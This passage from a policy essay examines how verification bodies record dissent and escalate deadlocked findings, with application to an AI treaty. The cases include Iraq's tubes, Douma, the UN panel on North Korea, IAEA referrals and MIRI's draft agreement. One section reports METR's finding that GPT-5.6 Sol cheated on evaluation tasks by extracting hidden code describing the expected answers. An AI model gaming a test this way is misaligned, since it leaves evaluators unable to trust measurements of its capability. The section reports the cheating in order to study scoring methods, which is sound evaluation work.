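Senators could read the classified version, but few did. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* reports that 22 senators said they had read all of it before the vote, though the true number may be lower. An earlier press count of six relied on sign-in logs, which the Senate committee later said did not exist. Senators who read it reached different conclusions. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote against the war, while Pat Roberts came away believing Iraq had the weapons.

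Some of the doubts were also hard to find. INR called the African uranium story "highly dubious" on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. President Bush repeated the story in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

Placing the dissent more prominently would have helped only so much, because the president had already been told about it. A summary written for him reported that INR and the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons, according to Mother Jones, and he still cited the tubes in the same speech. INR's head, Carl Ford, told the commission that before the invasion he had told senior officials there might be no revived programme, the Arms Control Association reports. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it did not examine how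 politicians used them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported that officials tried to discredit the dissenting analysis once it became public, and that several analysts felt pressured to keep quiet.

The printed dissents had some value afterwards, because investigators could use them to establish who had doubted what, when and on which evidence, and so show that the mistake about the tubes had been avoidable.

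### Douma: objections that stayed out of the report

The OPCW had the opposite experience after it published a report with no dissent in it. In April 2018 an apparent gas attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It said the chemical was "likely" chlorine and that the gas had "possibly" come from two yellow cylinders at the scene (quoted in Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, 2019).

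The mission had no mandate to name a culprit. But the rebels had no aircraft, so if the cylinders had fallen from the air, the Syrian government was responsible. If somebody had carried them in, the scene could have been staged, as Syria and Russia claimed.

At least two inspectors had objected to the mission's conclusions. Ian Henderson, an engineer, thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His assessment is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the mission's report came out, and it appeared on a website in May, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had complained in June 2018 that a draft of the interim report left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. He also thought the draft overstated the chemical evidence,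 since the samples contained only tiny amounts of the chlorine compounds.

WikiLeaks published one of Whelan's emails in November 2019 and five more documents in December. Al-Bab points out that four of the six concerned the interim report, so they reveal little about what the team knew by March 2019. Henderson's complaint was broader. A summary circulated by the United Nations (2020) records him telling a meeting that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had occurred.

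The OPCW responded with an inquiry into the leaks. Its investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but neither inspector took part. They found that both men had deliberately broken confidentiality and lacked much of the evidence. They described Henderson's assessment as a personal document based on incomplete information. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reports that Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus and had left the organisation before the mission did most of its work.

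The inquiry was only partly independent, although the OPCW described it as independent in a headline on its *Douma* page. In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, Melono (2020) explained that the Director-General had appointed her, his own deputy, to lead it with the help of two outside investigators. More importantly, the inquiry examined who had leaked what. An engineer who lacked later evidence may well be wrong, but readers could judge that only by seeing the engineering argument beside the evidence against it.

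Syria used the gap to send the OPCW a list of questions about the inquiry and ask it to publish them on its website (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020).

In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with a mandate to identify those responsible answered the objections more fully. After nearly two years of work, including ballistic analysis and modelling of how the gas had spread, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 identified people. It also investigated the theory that somebody had staged the scene and found no solid evidence for it. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

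The later evidence indicates that the majority was right about Douma and the dissenters were probably wrong, whereas the dissenters were right about the aluminium tubes. Readers could not have known which side was right when the reports came out. If the OPCW had published the objections in 2019 with a detailed reply, Russia would surely have quoted them, but it could not have presented them as a secret.

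### The UN's experts on North Korea

The UN Security Council appointed a panel of experts in 2009 to report on whether countries were obeying its sanctions on North Korea. The panel eventually had eight members, including one each from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They served as individuals, but several of their governments paid close attention to what they signed.

The panel tried to agree on a single text but did not always succeed. In 2011, according to diplomats at the time, the Chinese expert did not sign the annual report, and China held up its publication. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove material about Russian breaches, and then blocked the altered version. In later reports the experts sometimes used footnotes to record that one or two members, usually unnamed, considered the evidence for a claim insufficient.

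The footnotes were a sensible compromise because they let the panel publish a finding that one expert would not support and showed exactly which sentence was in dispute. But a reader could not tell whether the unnamed expert had found a flaw in a satellite photograph or was acting on instructions from their government.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to have an end date, and accused the panel of repeating biased Western information. By then other governments were accusing Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. A few days before the mandate ran out at the end of April, UN monitors reported that debris from a strike on Kharkiv came from a North Korean model of missile.

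In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. The team published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. Russia and China are not members, so they cannot delay or weaken its reports.

Because the new team is made up of one side's allies, it has few disagreements to record, and its reports carry less weight with anyone who distrusts its members. Eight experts, including one from Russia and one from China, had signed most of the old panel's findings. The Russian and Chinese signatures added weight for the same reason that India's did in Vietnam.

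### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel has the best-developed rules of any expert body on AI. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

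The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the alert procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members (31 votes when all 60 seats are filled), so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The panel must give reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, not counting time spent waiting for more information. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

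The regulation has no rule on recording dissent. If 31 experts support an alert and 29 oppose it, the panel does not have to tell the AI Office about the 29. If only 30 support it, there is no alert, and nobody has to record that half the panel was worried. The panel's rules of procedure, which must cover voting, could fill this gap, but the panel can adopt them only in agreement with its secretariat, which the AI Office helps to provide. The rules may also include a silence procedure, under which a text passes if nobody objects in time, which would make doubt even harder to see.

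Unequal access to evidence is a more serious weakness. When the panel wants documents from a developer, at least a third of its members must authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the documents arrive, only the member leading the work and two colleagues may read them. The other 57 would have to vote based on what those three told them, and a member who suspected that the three had misread a document could not check.

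The restriction protects trade secrets, and 60 readers would be a lot. One remedy would be to let members who intend to vote against the lead expert choose one of the two colleagues.

The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the regulation does not mention votes or separate opinions. An expert who discloses a company's secrets to explain a dissent can lose their seat on the panel. This rule is reasonable, but it means dissenters need a proper channel inside the panel for explaining their disagreement.

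### Three figures for one model

Sometimes the best way to report a dispute over method is to print a set of numbers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score attempts that involved cheating, and it published the result under each scoring rule.

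| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model on the same tasks. METR stated which rule it normally uses, so nobody could accuse it of choosing one to get a particular result, and it warned that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still judged, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

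The range was reported more faithfully than the caveats about Iraq were. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave both the low and the high figure and explained why they differed. It probably helped that the disagreement was the main result and that METR wrote its own public summary, though the stakes were also much lower than those of a war.

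Inspectors could report a training run in the same way. For the 2,000-chip site, if the operator's slow code accounts for all the time, the total is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP without repeated operations and 1.02 × 10^24 with them. If the chips trained at 40% utilisation throughout, the total is about 2.1 × 10^24. The limit is 10^24, so the council would see that whether the run exceeded it depends on two choices, one about engineering and one about what the agreement means.

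OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's report, a weakness that a verification body should avoid. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the review was meant only to protect confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public material, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

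### A procedure for minority reports

The rules for dissent have to work whether the minority is right, as it was about the tubes, or wrong, as it probably was about Douma. An AI verification body could adopt rules like the following.

Any inspector who worked on a case may attach a signed dissent of a page or two. A full minority report needs the support of more inspectors, perhaps a quarter of the team, because it takes up more of everyone's time. The head of the inspectorate lists the team's members before the inspection begins. Henderson and the OPCW disagreed about whether he had belonged to the Douma mission, and the argument distracted from what he had written.

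The majority and the minority see the same evidence on the same day, and the minority can order a limited number of checks that the majority considers pointless. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, to see whether Iraq's aluminum tubes fitted it. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. If an outvoted specialist had been able to order one more check, the agency could have had the answer before the war.

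The minority has a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to write its dissent after receiving the majority's draft. When that time ends, the report goes to the council with whatever is ready. In an urgent case, the majority's finding goes out at once, with a note that a dissent will follow.

Each disagreement is labeled as one of fact, method, inference or meaning. If P also doubted the operator's claim that 500 chips had been off for repairs, the labels for the 2,000-chip site might look like this.

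| Point in dispute | Kind | P | Q | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Were 500 chips switched off? | Fact | Doubts it | Accepts it | Records for each server |
| How fast could these chips train? | Method | Assumes 40% utilisation | Uses the tested 15% | Comparing the code's power use with the site's records |
| Did the spare time hide a second run? | Inference | 80% likely | 31% likely | Network records, if they still exist |
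| Do repeated operations count? | Meaning | Yes | No | A ruling by the council |

The council can then send the first three disputes back for more work and deal with the last one itself.

The majority must answer each point in writing, as India answered Poland in 1962, and include its answer in the same document. Readers will then see whether it has evidence that defeats the objection or is simply repeating its conclusion.

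Meter data, code and intelligence go into a confidential annex for the council. The public version keeps every disagreement and every statement of confidence, and everyone who signed the full report must approve the public version. The inspected party may ask the inspectorate to remove trade secrets but not conclusions. A reviewer employed by neither side settles disputes about deletions, and a mark in the text shows where each deletion was made.

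### How minority reports go wrong

The most likely problem is false balance. If 28 inspectors agree and two do not, two documents of equal length make the case look evenly split, so the report should give the numbers on its first page. It should also give each side's reasons, as well as names and job titles, because numbers and credentials are poor guides to who is right. The US Army's analysts were the government's official experts on conventional weapons, and their view that the tubes made poor rocket casings made the CIA more confident. The commission found that the two analysts mainly responsible did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket in question.

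A government may order an inspector from its country to dissent. Poland recalled inspectors for agreeing with their colleagues, and an AI verification body could face the same pressure from a state with a company to protect. Nobody can reliably prove that a dissent was written on instruction, but the body can make such dissents more awkward to write. It can require dissenters to state what evidence would change their minds, and it can publish how often inspectors of each nationality have dissented in favour of their own government. An honest inspector may also have a lopsided record, so the figures should be used only as a reason to ask questions.

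Suppressed dissent is hard to detect from outside, because a report that omits a disagreement looks the same as one where nobody disagreed. Each inspector could sign a statement confirming that they had a chance to object. If some inspectors have not signed, the council should ask them why. The verification body should also protect inspectors who take an ignored objection straight to the council, since they may otherwise leak it.

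Staff who dissent can damage their careers. Two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability lost their positions for "causing waves", according to Cirincione (2005). An inspector on loan from a national laboratory could lose a career at home for clearing a rival's data centre. Anonymity would help, but it would also hide the dissenter's expertise and protect anyone acting on orders. A workable compromise is to print the dissenter's field and experience and leave the name with an official outside the inspectorate. The confidential annex should also omit the name, because delegates of the inspector's own government will read it. In a small team, colleagues will guess who dissented, so fixed contracts and a right of appeal against dismissal probably matter more than anonymity.

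### Evidence that readers explain away

Even a complete and fair record of a disagreement may not persuade someone who has already decided. In the commission's account, when Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called the statement a cover story. They suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the disagreement among American agencies, and so treated even the published dissent as a sign of Iraqi deception. The commission concluded that by then some analysts held a theory that no evidence could disprove.

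The analysts were partly right. Iraq would have said "rockets" whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so its statement was almost no evidence either way. But the tubes also matched the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared in 1996. That match was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets than if they were for centrifuges, and it should have changed the analysts' view substantially. They were wrong to dismiss it for a reason that applied only to Iraq's statement.

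Minority reports can make it harder to explain away a test result after seeing it. Before the test, each side could write down which result would count against it. P might state that if the slow code's power use closely matched the site's records, the chance of a secret run would fall below 50%. If the two did match and P then suggested that the operator had faked the pattern, the council could see that P had not raised this possibility before. P might still be right, but would have to produce evidence of faking.

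None of this binds a political leader. Bush had the dissent on the tubes in a summary written for him, and better drafting would not have obliged him to accept it. Plan A has a similar weakness. Its supporters imagine failures in which the monitoring works but the people in charge convince themselves to disregard the warning. A technical report can take away the excuse that nobody told them, but only the rules of the council, or of whatever body stands above it, can require them to respond.

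## Sending a deadlocked finding to a wider forum

A council that cannot decide whether a country broke an agreement can escalate the case to a larger or higher body. Escalation helps only if the member that blocked the council has less power to block the next forum. Moving a dispute between the United States and China to the UN Security Council would do little to resolve it, because both have a veto there.

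| Route | Who can start it | Who can block it | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference of all parties (chemical weapons rules) | One third of members can call a special session | A little over one third of those voting | Existing powers stay as they are |
| UN Security Council | Any UN member, or an agency's board | Any of the five permanent members, or seven of the fifteen withholding support | No action |
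| Security Council with a reversed veto (2015 Iran deal) | Any country in the deal | Only nine votes with no veto against them | Sanctions return |
| UN General Assembly | Nine Security Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session | A little over one third of those voting | No recommendation |
| Court or arbitrators | Either side, if both have accepted the court's authority | A state that never accepted it | The case can go on without a party that stays away |
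| Back to the parties | Any of them | Any of them | Each does what it thinks best |

### Nuclear referrals to the Security Council

The IAEA's Board of Governors can report a country to the Security Council by a simple majority of those voting. Russia and China have no veto on the Board, so they cannot stop a referral, but they can veto the Council's response.

| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained | What the Security Council did |
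| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Had no referral yet |
| February 2006 | Report Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 | Imposed sanctions after ten months |
| June 2011 | Syria is in non-compliance; report it | 17 | 6 | 11 | Discussed it and took no action |
| June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Had no referral yet |
| November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium and its bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 | Had no referral yet |
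| June 2026 | Iran must give access and information | 21 | 3 | 10 | Had no referral yet |
| September 2026 | Report Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 | Held a meeting on 27 October |

The referral of 2006 had the strongest effect. The Board had delayed it for months to give negotiators more time, but in January Iran restarted its enrichment work. Russia and China, which had abstained on the finding the previous September, now voted to send the case to the Security Council. In July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and on 23 December it unanimously imposed its first sanctions. The referral gained the agency the Council's support, but Iran responded by ending the wider access it had voluntarily given inspectors, so they could see less of the programme.

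Syria's case concerned a desert building that Israel had bombed in September 2007. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of uranium. By May 2011 the agency had concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding, which was enough because abstentions did not count. Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a destroyed reactor could not threaten anyone's security, and the Security Council took no action.

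The latest Iranian case began with the finding of 12 June 2025, which The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* links to the later referral. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in a letter quoted in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* whether the agency was again giving political cover to attacks on his country. The finding probably did not cause the Israeli attack, since Israel must have planned such a large operation well before the vote. But a government that expects bombing to follow a finding has less reason to let inspectors in.

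The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of that month. Iran has since let them into undamaged sites occasionally, but not into the bombed ones. Before the attacks, the agency could verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further. It does not know what has happened to that material since. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

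In June 2026 the Board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). It made the referral on 9 September. Russia and China opposed the referral and joined Iran in a statement that it had no legal basis. When the Council met on 27 October to hear from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so they lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The Council could discuss Iran, but Russia and China could still veto any measure against it.

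By mid-November the agency was asking for less. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a report in which Grossi encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" towards letting inspectors back. The only site inspectors had recently visited was the Bushehr power station.

The votes against Iran on the Board rose from 19 in 2025 to 23 in September 2026, but this made little difference at the UN Security Council. The 2006 referral led to sanctions because Russia and China had come to support it. A referral from an AI council would depend on the same five permanent members, and most of the largest training runs take place in two of those countries.

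### The chemical weapons conference takes over

Supporters of an investigation can sometimes move it to a body where no member has a veto. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. Its mandate needed regular renewal, which gave Russia repeated chances to end it with a veto.

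Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the team reported that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The draft had received 11 of the Council's 15 votes. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft, which had received 11 votes, and on 17 November it vetoed a Japanese proposal for just 30 more days, which had received 12. The investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun because it was too dangerous, and Russia complained about this. The lack of a visit was a reason to doubt parts of the report, but ending the team did not improve the evidence.

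Britain and its allies then went to the OPCW's conference, where every member has one vote and a decision needs two thirds of those voting. At a special session in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify the attackers. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. Because the majority had given the work to a permanent organisation, Russia could no longer stop it by vetoing a renewal. It tried to block the funding instead, but lost the budget vote that November 99 to 27.

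The new team later attributed the Douma attack and several others to the Syrian air force. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. This was a modest penalty for killing civilians with poison gas. The conference could establish responsibility and embarrass Syria, but only the Security Council could impose sanctions binding on every country, and Russia and China had vetoed such sanctions in February 2017.

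An AI agreement could copy this route if it had a conference with real powers. MIRI's September 2025 draft has one that meets every year. The November draft has only a review conference. Every three years, the council invites all parties to assess how the agreement is working, and any change still needs the consent of the United States and China.

### The reversed veto in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal made the veto work in favour of enforcement. Western governments would lift the UN sanctions only if they could restore them without Russian and Chinese consent, which a normal resolution would have required. The negotiators therefore wrote a resolution that required a vote to keep the sanctions off, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

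A country that thought Iran was breaking the deal first took its complaint to the Joint Commission, the same body that voted on access to suspected sites. The commission, the foreign ministers and an optional advisory panel together had at least 35 days to settle it. If they failed, the complaining country could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions then returned unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. The United States, Britain and France could each ensure the sanctions returned by vetoing that resolution. The clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

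The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members replied that a country outside the deal could not invoke the procedure, and the Council's presidents refused to act. The drafters had settled who could block it but left room for dispute over who could start it.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, started the process of restoring the sanctions on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions off received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day, New York time. Nobody needed a veto, because neither resolution came close to the required nine votes.

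Russia, China and Iran deny that any of this was valid. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal and skipped steps in its dispute procedure. They also say that the resolution behind the deal and the sanctions both expired on 18 October 2025, a claim reported in JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The Western governments consider the sanctions binding on everyone, so the two groups of countries now disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

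The reversed veto also did not cover the staff who would monitor the sanctions. In September 2026 the United States asked the Security Council to extend the mandate of a panel of experts to do this monitoring. Russia and China vetoed the extension on 17 September, although 11 members voted for it and 2 abstained (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, then promised an independent panel outside the Council (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). It would probably resemble the team that 11 countries set up to monitor North Korea.

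The World Trade Organization had a similar problem. Its members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing appeal judges takes consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals court had too few judges to hear cases. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing, because no court can hear the appeal.

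Negotiators who want a reversed veto in an AI agreement should therefore apply it to the budget, the staff and the inspectors' mandate as well as to the penalty. They would also have to persuade the United States and China to accept it. Iran accepted a reversed veto because it wanted the sanctions lifted, and Russia and China accepted it because the sanctions would fall mainly on another country.

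### Abolishing the veto, or going around it

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear control to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, under which no country could veto the punishment of violations. He said "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity and inspect all other nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

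Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, discuss controls afterwards and keep the veto. In December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The veto was one of several obstacles. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory while only the Americans had the bomb, and most UN members sided with Washington. Still, Baruch's logic was sound, since a country that can veto its own punishment has little reason to fear it. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the demand was pointless. He argued that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were, and that a good inspection system would at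 least give other countries warning. MIRI's November draft is closer to Acheson's view. It lets both powers keep their vetoes and relies on each to notice what the other is doing.

When a veto stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950. It can recommend measures, including force, but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Nine Council members can vote to call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice, and that vote cannot be vetoed.

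Sending a deadlocked issue to a wider forum worked in 1956, when Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire in the UN Security Council after attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Council voted to call the General Assembly into session, and the Assembly demanded a ceasefire on 2 November by 64 votes to 5 and soon sent peacekeepers. Britain stopped mainly because the United States refused to support the pound. The Assembly's vote made it much easier for Washington to put pressure on an ally, but would probably have achieved little without that pressure.

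The Assembly can also gather evidence. In December 2016, when the Security Council was deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up an office that collects evidence for future criminal trials. The office had no right to enter Syria, so it relied on witnesses, documents and other investigators. An Assembly team looking into a secret training run would also have no right to enter the country, and meter readings are harder to obtain from abroad than testimony.

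Since April 2022 the Assembly has met automatically within ten working days of any veto, so that the country responsible can explain itself. It met on 1 October 2026 to discuss the Iran panel. Nothing changed, but Russia's ambassador had to give his reasons for the veto in public.

### Courts and arbitrators

Judges and arbitrators are best at disputes in which everyone accepts what happened but disagrees about what the agreement means, such as whether repeated operations count towards the limit. Judges would be less useful for deciding whether P or Q has the better estimate of a chip's efficiency.

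The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Neither the United States nor China accepts that authority in general, so an AI agreement would need its own clause accepting it. The court can move quickly. Ukraine brought a case against Russia on 26 February 2022, and 18 days later the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its invasion. Russia ignored the order. A state that wins a final judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to obey a judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

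Arbitration can stop a state from blocking a case by refusing to take part. Under the IAEA's usual agreements, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If a side fails to name one within 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice can do so. The only subject the agreements exclude from arbitration is a finding by the IAEA's Board that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. An accused state can therefore dispute what its obligations mean without delaying the most urgent finding. An AI agreement could also allow arbitration over what obligations mean but exclude the verification body's most urgent findings.

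### Disputes in MIRI's November draft

Suppose France suspects that an American company is running the 2,000-chip site above the limit. Under Article XI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, France notifies the United States and sends the complaint to the Director-General and the council. The American government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but the drafters chose five because AI moves faster, and they think five may still be too long.

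If the answer does not satisfy France, it can ask the council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The council may have the technical staff collect documents, hold closed meetings and recommend a solution. If the council determines that the United States broke the agreement, it can require more monitoring, make the United States give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend action by other parties. Article XI sets no deadline for any of these steps.

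Because the council needs consensus, the United States can block both the inspection and the determination. The draft's commentary suggests that the council could pass its recommendations to the UN, as the OPCW's council can, but a deadlocked council would have none to pass on. France itself could appeal to the Security Council, but its veto there cannot override the American one.

The remaining step is a "Protective Action" under Article XII. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, may act without the council's approval. It may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it must first try gentler measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

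Under the draft, any such action must be necessary and proportionate, with as little harm to civilians as practical. The attacker may not use it to take territory or change a government, and must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate if the attacker meets these requirements. The council reviews every action afterwards and can penalise unjustified ones.

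A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. It can still be attacked after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence. The drafters wrote these terms with North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind.

### Whether the threat of force deters cheating

The drafters defend Article XII by arguing that states will protect themselves whatever the agreement says. They think writing the threat down makes it clearer to a potential cheater and lets the agreement set limits on it. They set short deadlines in Article XI, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. Unlike the draft's milder penalties, Article XII can also be used against a country that has blocked every decision in the council.

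A threat deters only if complying makes a country safer. Suppose a state gains G by cheating and loses C if somebody attacks its data centres. The chance of an attack is q if it cheats and r if it complies. Cheating is then worth G − qC and complying is worth −rC, so complying is the better choice when

(q − r) × C > G

If the harm from an attack is ten times the gain from cheating, the chance of attack must be more than 10 percentage points higher for cheats (q) than for honest states (r). A 30% chance for cheats and a 5% chance for honest states is enough to deter cheating. If rivals' false accusations raise the chance for honest states to 25%, the threat no longer deters cheating, even though cheats still face a 30% chance. False accusations therefore harm honest states and also weaken their incentive to comply.

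Article XII does little to keep r low. The accuser judges whether its own evidence is credible, and the evidence may be secret. The review comes after the attack and needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Either could also misuse the article to cripple a competitor and present the attack as a safety measure, despite the draft's list of forbidden motives. A false accusation can also be sincere, as it was for many of the officials who took the United States to war in 2003 believing what they said about Iraq's weapons.

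Attacks can also destroy the means of checking what happened. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq then greatly expanded a secret nuclear programme that inspectors did not find for ten years. The attacks on Iran in 2025 damaged its enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to locate uranium they had been measuring. A strike on a data centre would carry a similar risk, because the operator might already have copied the model.

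The threat in Article XII would also deter smaller countries more than the United States and China, the two most likely to build superintelligence. Because both have nuclear weapons, neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a much larger war. A cyberattack would be less dangerous but easier to deny and to misread.

Using force over the 2,000-chip site would be hard to justify. At 40% utilisation, the site would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, less than the drafters' figure of 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A run of that size breaks Article IV but is weak evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft would be safer if it made this distinction explicit, perhaps by setting a much higher FLOP figure below which no party could use force.

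Negotiators could also forbid force unless the suspect has refused an inspection. An innocent country could then protect itself by letting inspectors in, which would lower r, and the accuser would learn something from a refusal. This would work only if the suspect could not quietly veto the inspection request in the council. The rule might also need an exception for a run that could finish before inspectors arrived, but a government in a hurry would be tempted to use that exception every time.

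### Plan A leaves disputes to bargaining

Under Plan A, a disagreement can lead to the destruction of an industry in fewer steps than under MIRI's draft. American and Chinese leaders bargain, and if they fail, either can shut down the other's chips and expect the same in return. The critic who called this half an agreement expects it to regularly produce something like the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who signed would accept a definite danger, that a rival could shut down the country's chips, to avoid a danger from AI that still looked uncertain.

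The critic also worries about shutdowns unrelated to safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from a shutdown that hurt both. A leader might also trigger one through bad judgement or in a panic. Friedman adds that chips placed where a rival can reach them create pressure to strike first during a false alarm, because whoever waits may lose the chance. Nuclear submarines ease that pressure because, unlike data centres, they can survive an attack and answer it.

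The author who replied for Plan A said that his team might work on a dispute procedure later. He argued that improvising with full information is better than the present situation. That is a fair reason to prefer the plan to no agreement at all, but a weaker answer to the charge that governments would refuse to sign. According to Friedman, the team itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

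The critic suspects that the gap in Plan A exists because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing. If he is right, his own call for a procedure does not help much. Friedman suggests starting smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can take back, and a third party to resolve disputes. Two governments might let an arbitrator decide whether a chip count was complete long before they would let one decide whether to halt a frontier project. A few years of minor rulings could show whether each government complies with decisions against it.

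### Pausing the run during the dispute

All of these routes take time, and the chips may be running throughout. At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 chips perform

2,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day

If someone complains on the day training starts and the operator keeps training, the site will have done the following by the time each procedure finishes.

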